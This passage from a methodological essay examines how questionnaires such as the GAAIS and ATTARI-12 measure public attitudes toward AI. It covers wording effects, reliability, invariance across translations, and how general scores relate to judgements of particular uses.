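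A recent Chinese study leaves the same question open. For *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave a translation of the ATTARI-12 to undergraduates at a regional university. They randomly split the 920 valid questionnaires in half and analysed each half separately. In both halves, the six favourable items formed one factor and the six unfavourable items another. The two factors correlated at 0.47 in one half and 0.61 in the other. Hierarchical omega was only 0.54, so the case for a single score was much weaker than in the American sample.

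Li and colleagues also tried a model with separate factors for thinking, feeling and behaviour, the three facets in the questionnaire's design. These factors correlated above 0.98, and some estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. The researchers concluded that the facets were not separable in their sample.

However, the questionnaire's layout helps produce such high values. Each facet has two favourable and two unfavourable items, so only two of the six pairs within a facet have the same direction (both favourable or both unfavourable), compared with eight of the 16 pairs between any two facets. Suppose that items correlate at 0.35 when they have the same direction and at 0.17 when they do not. The average correlation is then 0.23 within a facet but 0.26 between facets. A model that ignores direction can match this pattern only with facet correlations above 1. The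 Chinese result therefore confirms that answers group by item direction, but it is weak evidence that students' thoughts and feelings about AI are the same.

Li and colleagues believe the two factors reflect emotional valence, meaning that students organise their views of AI by whether their impressions are good or bad. They did not report a model with a wording factor. They did use Harman's single-factor test, a common check in which one dominant factor suggests that the measurement method distorted the answers. The largest factor accounted for 26% of the variance, below the usual limit of 40%. But the test is of little use for detecting a wording effect, because such an effect splits the items into two factors, making a single dominant factor less likely.

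A tendency to agree with statements, or similar item wording, may explain some of the evidence for two dimensions. The distress questionnaire, like the AIAI, asks people how far statements apply to them, so those who readily endorse statements will score higher on it and on both AIAI subscales. This may account for some of the AIAI's link with distress. In the first GAAIS study, the negative subscale correlated at 0.43 with a measure of insecurity about technology, and the positive subscale at only 0.22. The insecurity items, like those in the negative subscale, are unfavourable statements with reversed scores, so similar wording may account for some of the difference. The education result is harder to explain this way, because a tendency to agree would move both AIAI subscales in the same direction.

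### Telling a wording effect from real ambivalence

The main obstacle is that wording and content usually change together. Favourable items tend to describe benefits or enthusiasm, while unfavourable ones describe harm or unease. To separate the two, a researcher would have to write items on both subjects in both directions:

| Subject | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | AI is safe. | AI is dangerous. |
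| Usefulness | AI is useful. | AI is useless. |

If risk and usefulness are separate attitudes, answers to "safe" should correlate mainly with reversed answers to "dangerous". If wording creates the factors, they should correlate mainly with answers to "useful" instead. If both patterns appear, the researcher could estimate how much the attitudes and the wording each contribute.

None of the general scales discussed so far has a full set of such items, but the AIAI allows a partial test. Two of its positive items concern possible harms. One states that AI makes fair and transparent decisions, and the other that the people and organisations developing it are well-meaning. Both correlate at 0.54 or more with the other positive items, such as those on healthcare and sustainability, but at no more than 0.26 with any of the negative ones. If content determined the factors, the two items should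 be closely related to the worries about misuse and manipulation. These correlations suggest that the AIAI separates favourable from unfavourable answers more than usefulness from risk. They aren't decisive, because Krägeloh and colleagues selected the positive items for how well they fitted together.

The GAAIS draft also had a statement that could have helped test whether risk and usefulness are separate, "Artificial intelligence is limited in its abilities". It is worded unfavourably and concerns performance rather than danger. About half of the respondents agreed with it, but Schepman and Rodway dropped it during item selection.

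Researchers could also directly measure people's tendency to agree by adding statements on unrelated subjects, including pairs that contradict each other. If the correlation between the AI subscales rises towards 1 once the analysis allows for this tendency, wording caused much of the gap. If the correlation hardly changes, real ambivalence becomes more likely. Researchers could also ask people whether they have mixed feelings about AI, and which benefits and harms they have in mind. Truly ambivalent people should be able to name both, which people who agreed out of habit may struggle to do.

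The usual screening for careless answers can make matters worse. Li and colleagues sensibly excluded students who chose the same option for all 12 items, but this rule would also remove a careful respondent who somewhat agreed with every statement because they saw AI as both risky and useful.

### What a single total hides

If they answer sincerely, a person who chooses 4 ("somewhat agree") for every GAAIS item is ambivalent, while a person who chooses 3 ("neutral") for every item is indifferent.

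| Respondent | Positive subscale | Negative subscale, reverse-scored | Average of the two subscales | Mean of all 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (all 4s) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Indifferent (all 3s) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The average of the two subscales is the same for both people. To see why, let *P* be a person's mean answer to the favourable items and *N* their mean answer to the unfavourable items before reverse scoring. The average of the subscales is

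(P + 6 − N)/2 = 3 + (P − N)/2.

The average depends only on the difference between *P* and *N*, which is zero for both respondents. Their sums of *P* and *N* differ, at 8 for the ambivalent person and 6 for the indifferent one, but the average discards this information. A tendency to agree also raises the sum, so researchers have to rule it out before interpreting a high sum as ambivalence.

The mean of all 20 items does differ, but only because the positive items outnumber the negative ones. The ambivalent person scores (12 × 4 + 8 × 2)/20 = 3.2, and so appears slightly favourable towards AI. Someone who answered 4 to four favourable items and 3 to the other 16 would also score 3.2, without expressing any worry.

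Applied researchers still report such totals, against Schepman and Rodway's advice. Bozkurt and Özdoğan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes and Time Management Among Undergraduate Nursing Students*, surveyed 360 students in Turkey and reported a mean total of 68.92 out of 100. Their subscale means were 43.90 for the positive items and 22.98 for the negative ones, which add up to 66.88. The figures match if the negative mean is the score before reversal. On eight five-point items, 22.98 becomes 48 − 22.98 = 25.02, and 43.90 + 25.02 = 68.92. Their table therefore lists a negative score that rises with worry alongside a total that rises with favourable attitudes.

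A larger problem is that the two subscales were almost unrelated, as their standard deviations show. If two scores are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. The subscales had standard deviations of 6.87 and 5.75, so their variances add up to 80.3. The variance of the total was 9.21², or 84.8. The small difference implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between the positive and reverse-scored negative subscales. These students' views of the drawbacks could not have been predicted well from their views of the benefits, yet the total combines the two as if they were one attitude.

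Cronbach's alpha was an easy-to-miss sign of this. It was 0.834 for the total, which researchers normally consider good, but that was lower than the 0.873 and 0.860 for the subscales. If all 20 items had correlated with one another as strongly as the 12 positive ones did, alpha for the total would have been about 0.92.

The near-zero correlation among Turkish students may reflect the order of the items rather than two independent attitudes. The Turkish version puts the positive items first (1 to 12) and the negative items last (13 to 20), whereas Schepman and Rodway mixed them. If the students saw the items in numerical order, they may have settled into one pattern of answers for the first block and another for the second.

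The same drop in alpha appears in *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing*, a survey of 878 Chinese nurses by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025). Alpha was 0.952 and 0.955 for the subscales but 0.903 for the total. If the items had similar variances, these figures imply that the average correlation between a positive item and a reverse-scored negative item was close to zero.

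Zeng and colleagues nevertheless used the total score to help explain why nurses who know more about AI are more willing to use it, and attributed 14.58% of the overall effect to general attitudes. Their model cannot show whether knowledgeable nurses expected more benefits, had fewer worries or both, but entering the two subscales separately would have shown this. Hospitals would need to know before designing the training the study recommends, because a course on useful applications would differ from one on privacy and errors.

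### Forcing a choice between opportunity and risk

Some surveys put risk and opportunity at opposite ends of a single scale. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society". Answers ran from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). The item is quick to answer and easy to translate, and it avoids bias from people's tendency to agree with statements because it doesn't ask them to agree with one.

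However, it measures the balance between opportunity and risk, not the amount of either. Someone who expects both enormous benefits and enormous dangers may choose 4, and so may someone who expects little of either. Someone who sees serious risks but even greater opportunities may choose 3.

When Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with different perceptions of risk, they classed answers of 1 to 3 as low risk and 5 to 7 as high risk, and left out everyone who chose 4. The high-risk group had a stronger preference for regulation that puts safety before innovation. This supports a conclusion about people who see AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, but not about what ambivalent people want, because those who chose the midpoint are missing and others may be in the low-risk group despite serious concerns. In a separate analysis of support for regulation in general, Lundgren and Tallberg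 kept the people who chose 4 but labelled them "neutral", which describes indifferent people better than ambivalent ones.

The alternative is to ask about risk and benefit separately. Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, adapted such questions for a survey in Germany with a final sample of 1,099. Respondents rated the risk posed by AI "completely independent of how big you think a possible benefit is", and then rated the benefit independently of the risk. They gave both ratings on ten-point scales for society as a whole, for themselves, and for family and friends. The average was 4.9 for risk and 5.82 for benefit.

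These averages don't show whether the same people rated both highly. The study also divided respondents into five groups by their preferences for the ethical design of AI. The group with the highest average benefit rating, 6.18, had the lowest for risk, 4.18, and the group with the lowest benefit rating, 5.54, had the highest for risk, 5.29. So groups that saw more benefit tended to see less risk, even though respondents were told to treat the two as independent. Five group averages are too few to establish how closely the two judgements are related among individuals.

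Separate ratings make the questionnaire longer, and they can be skewed by people who favour high numbers on any scale, much as some people tend to agree with any statement. But they give researchers more information. Subtracting one rating from the other gives the balance between risk and usefulness, and the two ratings can't be recovered from a single answer of 4 on a combined scale.

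## How reliable and comparable are the scores?

The first GAAIS study reported alphas of 0.88 for the positive subscale and 0.83 for the negative, but it had only about 100 participants. Later studies have mostly produced similar figures. Şahin and Yıldırım (2024) combined the results of 19 of them in *The general attitudes towards artificial intelligence (GAAIS)* and found alphas of 0.863 for the positive subscale, 0.828 for the negative and 0.881 for all 20 items. Cicero (2025) tested an Italian version on two samples and found subscale alphas between 0.83 and 0.86. *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context*, which used the GAAIS to check a new questionnaire on AI in defence, reports alphas of 0.91 and 0.86.

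Şahin and Yıldırım found 27 studies that had used all 20 items unchanged, but eight of these did not report reliability for their own respondents. This omission matters because reliability depends on who answers as well as on the questions. In the earlier example of four items, attitude and error each contributed a variance of 1, and alpha was 0.80. Suppose the same items are given to a group of AI engineers whose attitudes have a variance of only 0.25. With the error variance still 1, any two items correlate at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and alpha falls to 0.50. Şahin and Yıldırım found higher alphas in samples with a wider spread of ages, where attitudes probably differed more.

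### Why a lower alpha can belong to better items

The five-item ATAI looks much less reliable than the GAAIS. Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, report alphas of 0.65 for its acceptance items and 0.66 for its fear items. But alpha rises with the number of items, so a fair comparison has to remove the effect of length. Rearranging the formula for alpha gives the average correlation between items:

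r = alpha / (k − (k − 1)·alpha),

where k is again the number of items. For the two acceptance items, this is 0.65/(2 − 0.65) = 0.48. For the 12 positive GAAIS items, it is 0.88/(12 − 11 × 0.88) = 0.38.

| Score | Items | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAI acceptance | 2 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| ATAI fear | 3 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| GAAIS positive, first study | 12 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| GAAIS negative, first study | 8 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
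| GAAIS total, pooled | 20 | 0.881 | 0.27 |

The ATAI acceptance items correlate more strongly with each other than the positive GAAIS items do, and their alpha is lower only because there are two of them. Twelve items that correlated at 0.48 would have an alpha of 0.92. The GAAIS total has the lowest average correlation in the table because it combines two subscales that are only moderately related, but it has the highest alpha because it has many items.

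Whatever the reason for a low alpha, the ATAI scores still contain measurement error, which weakens their observed correlations with other measures. If acceptance of AI truly correlated at 0.5 with a perfectly measured outcome, a researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.40 if the acceptance score had a reliability of 0.65, and about 0.47 if it had a reliability of 0.88.

Even with a good alpha, individual scores are fairly imprecise. In *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025) gave a Hungarian translation of the scale to 704 people from a university community, most of them women. The alphas were 0.85 for positive scores and 0.81 for negative scores. Positive scores had a standard deviation of 0.63, so the typical error in one person's score was 0.63 × √(1 − 0.85) = 0.24. Someone who scored 3.3 could therefore easily have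 a true score of 2.9 or 3.7. Averages over hundreds of people are much more precise, so the scale is better suited to comparing groups than to making decisions about individuals, such as which nurses need a training course.

A subscale can also have an acceptable alpha when one of its items barely correlates with the others. In the Hungarian data, the statement that AI systems make many errors loaded only 0.13 on the negative factor, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 in the two British studies. Its correlation with the rest of the subscale was 0.10, yet the subscale's alpha still looked respectable. This may be because enthusiasts use AI often and so know its mistakes at least as well as sceptics do. Researchers who study reactions to an AI's errors should check this item separately.

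Very high alphas deserve some suspicion too. Zeng and colleagues obtained alphas of about 0.95 from Chinese nurses, which imply average correlations of 0.62 among the positive items and 0.73 among the negative ones, well above the British figure of 0.38. The nurses may have had unusually consistent views, but people who tick the same column throughout a block of questions would produce the same result.

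### Do scores last?

Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether people would give similar answers later. To measure that stability, called test–retest reliability, researchers give the same people the questionnaire again and correlate the two sets of scores. They have rarely done this for attitudes toward AI. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* lists the lack of a retest among its limitations.

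*Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* does include one, for a scale about generative AI (AI that produces text or images). The scores of 378 postgraduate students in China correlated at 0.856 across the two rounds. This is good evidence that the students kept roughly the same order, from least to most favourable, but it doesn't show that their attitudes stayed at the same level. The correlation would be 1 even if every student had become exactly one point more negative.

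Even with a correlation of 0.856, individual scores can also change considerably between rounds. If scores are equally spread out in both rounds, the standard deviation of the changes is √(2 × (1 − 0.856)) = 0.54 times that of the scores themselves. Shifts of half a standard deviation were therefore common among students who had simply answered twice. If one person's score drops by that much after a news story about AI, the drop is very weak evidence that the story had an effect.

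### What translators changed

The Spanish researchers gave all 20 GAAIS items to 644 people and found that the two-factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.851. They removed four items with low loadings and allowed the errors of three pairs of similar items to correlate, which raised the index to 0.926. They then split the sample in half and found an acceptable fit in each half. This is weaker confirmation than an acceptable fit in new data would be, because they had used both halves to decide which items to remove.

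Two of the removed items are negative (organisations use AI unethically, and AI systems make many errors). The other two are positive (an AI agent would be better than an employee in many routine jobs, and the respondent is impressed by what AI can do). The researchers argue that the remaining items cover closely related content. That is hard to accept for the item about being impressed, because it was the only GAAIS item directly about appreciation, and without it the Spanish version measures even less appreciation than the original did.

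After these cuts, the alphas in the Spanish data were 0.840 and 0.808, but the average variance extracted was only 0.413 for the positive subscale and 0.472 for the negative one. This is the average share of an item's variance that its factor explains, and researchers usually want at least 0.50. On average, more than half of an item's variance came from something other than the attitude it was supposed to measure. Alpha can still be high in such cases because averaging many mediocre items can produce a fairly consistent score. The Spanish researchers suggest that the items cover a wide range of ideas, and that someone may find AI useful while fearing it.

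Rózsa and colleagues also found low loadings for the items on errors and unethical organisations, and for one stating that AI can perform better than humans. They kept all three so that their version would match the original. Their model fitted well under one estimation method, with a comparative fit index of 0.951, but less well under another, at 0.892. Cicero also kept all 20 items, but reached an acceptable fit only after allowing the error terms to correlate within two pairs of items. One pair was the items on errors and unethical organisations.

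Removing weak items reduces noise but also changes what an average means. The Hungarian respondents averaged 3.26 on the 12 positive items, but the same answers would have averaged 3.14 without the two items that the Spanish researchers removed. The gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and someone comparing Hungary with Spain could mistake it for a difference in national opinion.

An even simpler mistake is to overlook the scoring direction. Rózsa and colleagues report an average of 3.12 on the negative subscale, while the first British sample averaged 2.93. The British score uses the original direction, in which higher means less worried, but the Hungarian score rises with worry, as its correlation of −0.38 with the positive subscale shows. Reversing the Hungarian score gives 6 − 3.12 = 2.88, so the Hungarians were, if anything, slightly more worried. Without the reversal, they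 would seem less worried.

### Which comparisons are fair

Even with identical items and scoring, a questionnaire may work differently in different groups. Researchers test for this with a model in which each answer has three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error.

An item's loading is how steeply answers to it rise with the attitude. Its intercept is the expected answer from someone at a fixed reference point on the attitude. Measurement invariance means that loadings and intercepts are the same across the groups or occasions a researcher wants to compare. It has four levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

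| Level | What has to be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the general structure of people's views |
| Metric | Loadings | How strongly the attitude is related to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average attitudes |
| Strict | Error variances | The spread and reliability of the observed scores |

Most people who use these scales want to compare averages, which requires invariance at the scalar level. Suppose two countries are equally worried about AI, but one country's translation replaces "sinister" with a milder word, so people there agree with the item half a point more. On an eight-item subscale, this moves the country's average by only 0.06. If four items have translations that are too mild, the average moves by 0.25, although nobody is more worried. The AIAI statement that Krägeloh and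 colleagues dropped because of age differences had this kind of fault.

To test invariance, researchers fit a series of models that force more and more values to be equal across groups, and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse. By a common rule, the comparative fit index should not fall by more than 0.01 at any step. The Spanish version passed all four levels for men and women, with a largest drop of 0.007. The Hungarian version passed the first three, with changes of 0.001. Hungarian men scored somewhat higher than women on the positive subscale and lower on the negative one, and the invariance result supports reading this as a difference in attitudes rather than in how men and women understood the items. However, the sample included only about 150 men, so the test could have missed small problems.

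Neither result justifies comparing Spain with Hungary, because a scale can be invariant between men and women within one language without being invariant between languages. Cicero recommends testing the Italian version against the original and other translations, and Rózsa and colleagues plan a study with data from several countries. Until such tests are done, ranking countries by their average GAAIS scores is not very informative.

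### What the reviews found

Two reviews from 2026 suggest these gaps are common, at least in healthcare. *Measuring AI-Related Ability, Motivation, and Opportunity Among Healthcare Professionals* (van Treek, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 studies with 49 instruments that measured possible predictors of whether health workers and students accept AI. Thirty-six of the instruments met only the baseline criteria of one reliability estimate and one validity estimate. Researchers had many standardised questionnaires for attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, but they measured trust and risk perception inconsistently. Two studies may therefore report opposite findings about "perceived risk" because one asked about diagnostic errors and the other about job loss.

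Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues report in *On a Scale of 1 to 5* that they found no validated scale for perceived risk when planning a study of chatbot users, so they wrote their own. They also tested a widely cited 12-item scale of AI literacy on 122 people in the US, but discarded it because they could not reproduce its published factors. A scale validated in earlier samples may therefore not perform as well in a new one.

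In *Artificial Intelligence Attitude Measurement Instruments in Healthcare*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied COSMIN, a stricter set of standards for judging health questionnaires, to 17 instruments from 30 studies. COSMIN covers the quality of each validation study as well as the results. Most instruments had satisfactory factor structures and internal consistency. There was much less evidence on whether the items cover the right content, whether they work across cultures and whether scores agree with an outside criterion.

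Hu and colleagues still gave nine of the 17 instruments their highest recommendation. Under COSMIN, an instrument can earn this with sufficient content validity and at least low-quality evidence of internal consistency, so the recommendation does not mean that anyone has shown its scores to be comparable between countries or stable over time. Evidence of internal consistency is easier to get because alpha and factor analysis need data from only one survey, whereas a retest or a comparison between languages requires further data collection.

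### When "AI" comes to mean something else

An invariance test compares answers to identically worded items, but what respondents take "AI" to mean can change. The 2019 GAAIS definition of AI, as devices that do tasks needing human intelligence, predates ChatGPT. By the academic year 2024–2025, 122 of the 177 people in Cicero's second Italian sample used AI at least several times a week. Many respondents now probably think first of chatbots, although the scales include no question about this.

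Suppose a person's rating of AI in general is an average of their ratings of the kinds of AI that come to mind, weighted by how prominent each one is. The person rates chatbots 4 and facial recognition 2. If facial recognition has three quarters of the weight, the general rating is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. If chatbots later have three quarters of the weight, the general rating rises to 3.5, even though the person's opinion of each technology hasn't changed. News coverage can change the weights over several years, and the cases described in a study might change them within minutes.

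Invariance tests across years can detect some changes in what respondents take "AI" to mean. If they start thinking of chatbots instead of robots, their answers about errors might change more than their answers about spying, which would produce unequal intercepts. But the tests can't detect the shift if it makes every answer more favourable in the same way a better opinion of AI would.

A Swiss survey shows how hard it is to tell the two kinds of change apart. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as granting a loan, diagnosing an illness or releasing a prisoner. The average share of "not acceptable at all" answers across the seven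 decisions rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share of respondents who wanted only humans to make such decisions rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

Baumann and colleagues interpret this as growing scepticism, and their design rules out some other explanations. They weighted both samples to match the Swiss population. Both questionnaires explained AI as software that learns from data and makes decisions or predictions, gave examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, and told respondents not to think of film robots. The two questionnaires also covered the same decisions.

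However, respondents still had to interpret what kind of system was making the decision. By the second wave, 96% of them had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Someone asked about loans in 2022 may have imagined a program that calculates risk from a credit history, and then, in 2023, a chatbot that sometimes invents facts. That person could give a more negative answer without having changed their mind about the credit software a bank already uses. The bank should still take the answer seriously, because it would reflect a real change in what the person expects when they hear that "an AI system" will decide.

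To separate these explanations, the researchers could have described the loan program in one version of the question and a chatbot in another, or asked people afterwards what they had pictured. A change in answers is stronger evidence of a change in attitude if it also appears for a system described in detail. General scales are more prone to this problem than the Swiss survey, since they don't even specify a decision.

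An unchanged percentage can be just as misleading, because opinions may still have changed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of US adults think AI does more harm than good, almost the same as the 40% recorded in 2023, after a dip to 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% to 47% over the three years, so it must have fallen among older people. Over the same period, fewer Americans rated AI as worse than people at driving a car or giving medical advice.

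Researchers can try to get respondents to think of the same thing by defining AI for them, but the definition itself affects answers. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a US communications research group, asked 250 people to define AI in their own words. Some described computation or an imitation of human intelligence, while others described a sentient, autonomous being. They then rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", and answered some unrelated questions. Each person then read one of five short definitions, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again.

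All five definitions described AI as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data. Participants' understanding improved on average after reading one, and 21% reported that their understanding had changed. Two definitions worked best, one of which added that AI lacks human-like awareness. Both made people more likely to see AI as detecting patterns and less likely to focus on sentience.

The test is limited evidence about attitude scales. Because everyone read a definition, there was no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from answering the same statements twice or guessing what the researchers wanted. The statements also measured beliefs about what AI is, not how risky or useful people find it. Still, someone who stops picturing a conscious machine may well answer differently when asked whether AI might take control of people.

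This leaves long-running surveys to choose between keeping an old definition, which may confuse new respondents, and replacing it, which breaks the series. FrameWorks Institute ran the test before its main survey experiments of 2022 and 2023, and a definition based on finding patterns in data already seems an odd description of a chatbot that writes essays. The usual solution is to use both the old and new definitions for one year, giving each to a random half of the sample. The difference between the halves then estimates how much of the next change in scores comes from the new definition.

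## How does a general attitude relate to judgements of particular uses of AI?

Even with a clear definition, AI is hard to rate as a whole because respondents have to combine speech translation, medical diagnosis, facial recognition and many other uses into one answer. Schepman and Rodway warn that people may generalise from too few examples, or may have none in mind and rely on the general tone of media coverage. Kieslich and colleagues add that literature, films and comics depict so many kinds of AI that it is hard to know which one a respondent is picturing.

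People can imagine the consequences of using AI for a named task more easily than the consequences of AI in general. Questions about particular uses can also be used to check general scores. If people with favourable general attitudes were no more comfortable with actual uses of AI than anyone else, the general scores would have little value.

### Forty-two tasks from the newspapers

Schepman and Rodway carried out this check in their first GAAIS study, with the same 99 British workers. In February 2019 they searched the websites of the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times* for stories about AI and chose 14 from each. They reduced each story to a one-line task, such as "Driving a car" or "Spotting art forgeries". Participants first rated how comfortable they would feel with AI performing each of the 42 tasks, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable). They then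 rated how capable AI was at each task compared with humans, from 1 (much less capable) to 5 (much more capable).

Opinions varied widely from task to task. Of the 99 participants, 89 were comfortable with AI translating speech in real time, but only 12 were comfortable with AI acting as a family doctor, and only 7 with AI listening in on homes through virtual assistants to predict relationship breakdowns.

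People were generally more comfortable with tasks that they thought AI did well. Across the 42 tasks, average comfort and average perceived capability correlated at 0.83, with some exceptions. Seventy-one participants thought AI was better than humans at using facial recognition to fine jaywalkers by text message, yet only 37 were comfortable with it. Only 32 thought AI was better than humans at teaching sign language, but 89 were comfortable with it doing so. Schepman and Rodway suggest that people disliked AI issuing fines, and AI eavesdropping, because these uses were intrusive, however well AI might perform them.

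To compare these ratings with general attitudes, the researchers used factor analysis to sort the tasks into two groups. One group mostly involved large amounts of data or routine automation, such as checking legal documents. The other mostly involved human judgement, such as selecting staff. Each person's score for a group was their average rating of the tasks in it. The table shows how these scores correlated with the two GAAIS subscales.

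| Score for particular tasks | Positive subscale | Negative subscale (higher = fewer worries) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort: data and automation | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Comfort: human judgement | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Capability: data | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Capability: human judgement | 0.52 | 0.18 |

Comfort was more closely related to general attitudes than capability was, and both were more closely related to enthusiasm than to worry. When Schepman and Rodway put all four scores into one regression, only the two comfort scores significantly predicted either subscale. They suggest that people can believe in AI's potential while thinking that current systems perform poorly, whereas comfort is an emotional reaction and so closer to an attitude.

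The order of the questionnaires may also have contributed to the difference. The comfort ratings came straight after the general scale and the capability ratings came 42 answers later, so people's general answers may have influenced their comfort ratings more. An advantage of this order was that participants finished the general scale before they saw any of the tasks, so reading about eavesdropping assistants could not have lowered their general scores.

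Schepman and Rodway left out stories that might distress participants, which made their list of tasks milder. The comfort scores cover an even milder set of 23 of the 42 tasks. The researchers dropped tasks that did not fit either group well, including the jaywalking fines, the eavesdropping and a tool for bail decisions. The correlations in the table therefore apply to fairly ordinary uses of AI, and a general score may be a poorer guide to how people judge surveillance.

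The link with comfort persisted after chatbots arrived. When Schepman and Rodway tested the ten-item version of their scale in 2024, its subscales predicted comfort with seven types of AI application.

### Comparing topics is not comparing people

The German survey by Brauner and colleagues covered a wider range of possibilities, including many unpleasant ones. Each of the 1,100 participants rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 230 people rated each statement. The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100 and averaged them for each statement. For example, "improves our health" scored 5 for risk, 31 for benefit and 24 for overall value, while "supervises our private life" scored 67, −28 and −51.

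Across the 71 topics, average risk correlated at −0.52 with average benefit and at −0.80 with overall value. Benefit and value correlated at +0.90. Participants therefore usually saw riskier topics as less useful, but they saw self-driving cars as both risky (36) and useful (22), and AI that creates valuable art as neither (−11 and −38).

These figures depend partly on which topics the researchers chose. Statements such as "is misused by criminals" and "improves our health" already contain a judgement, and including more of them would probably make the correlation between risk and benefit more negative. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of topics could have produced spurious relationships.

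It is tempting to conclude from the −0.52 that a person who sees more risk in AI also sees less benefit. But this correlation compares topics, and a comparison of people can give the opposite result. Suppose that two people rate the risk and benefit of three uses of AI from 1 to 5:

| | Diagnosing illness (risk, benefit) | Granting loans (risk, benefit) | Monitoring homes (risk, benefit) | Person's average (risk, benefit) |
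|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Person B | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Topic average | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | |

Across topics, average perceived risk rises as average perceived benefit falls, with a correlation of −1. Yet person B sees more risk and more benefit than person A. Person A expects AI to have little effect of any kind, while person B expects it to do a lot of good and a lot of harm.

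Brauner and colleagues also compared people, which requires averaging each person's ratings over the topics that person saw and then correlating those averages. Across people, risk correlated at −0.64 with benefit and at −0.75 with overall value (although one table in the paper gives −0.71), and benefit correlated at +0.87 with value. In this sample, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. Chance may account for part of this pattern, because someone who happened to draw many sinister topics would report high risk and low benefit whatever their attitude.

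The correlation of −0.64 is also relevant to whether risk and usefulness are separate dimensions. It is similar in strength to the 0.59 between the two GAAIS factors after reverse scoring, even though the German participants marked a point between two opposites, such as "useless" and "useful", instead of agreeing or disagreeing with statements. A tendency to agree with statements therefore cannot explain why the German correlation is weaker than −1, although measurement error may partly explain this.

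### Experts and the public

The two kinds of correlation also differed in real data. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the German public with 119 academic AI experts, who rated the same topics, again a random 15 each. On average, the experts saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5), and their overall judgement was less negative (−4 against −20).

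Across topics, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was almost the same for the experts (−0.53) and the public (−0.52). Across people, it was only −0.30 for the experts, compared with −0.64 for the public, so an expert's view of the risks predicted their view of the benefits much less well than a member of the public's did. The paper's caption wrongly describes the correlations across people as correlations across topics.

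The difference between comparing people and comparing topics also affects the paper's conclusion that experts give less weight to risk. Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly risk and benefit each predicted overall value. In the comparison of people, the weight for risk was −0.20 among experts and −0.36 among the public. In the comparison of topics, the weights were nearly equal, at −0.48 and −0.50. Experts who saw more risk than other experts valued AI only a little less, but experts as a group rated riskier topics as less valuable, to about the same degree as the public.

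Expertise may not be the only reason for the gap between the groups. The experts had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Older members of the public tended to see more risk, so age could account for some of the gap. Most of the experts were men (93 of 119). They were volunteers from about 450 researchers the team contacted, and they answered in English rather than German.

A general score would also hide how much the gap between experts and the public varied by topic. Experts were much more positive than the public about AI deciding on medical treatments (39 against −15), but more negative about AI supervising people's behaviour in public (−51 against −22). Only about 25 experts rated each topic, so their averages could easily be off by ten points, but both differences are much larger than that. A government that knew only that experts viewed AI more favourably overall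 would wrongly expect them to be more relaxed about public surveillance.

### What domain-specific scales add

Researchers can get more detail by asking about AI in one field, or domain, at a time. In the test of the Threats of AI scale, Kieslich and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to answer about medical treatment, loans or recruitment. The table shows the average threat rating for each of the four functions, from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening). Each average is based on the scale's three items for that function.

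| What the AI does | Medical treatment | Loans | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Predicts | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Recommends | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Decides | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Medical AI seemed much less threatening than the other two when it only recognised something, but the gap was small when AI made the decision itself. A person's answer to the general item "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" may therefore depend on whether they imagine a system that reads X-rays or one that rejects job applications.

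Each respondent saw only one domain, so these data cannot show whether people who feel threatened by AI in recruitment also feel threatened by it in medicine. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, asked the same people about several domains. They adapted three favourable items from the ATTARI-12, one each on thinking, feeling and behaviour, by adding phrases such as "at work", "in medicine and healthcare" or "for learning and teaching". In Germany, 1,083 people answered the resulting nine items in May 2024 on a scale from 0 to 4.

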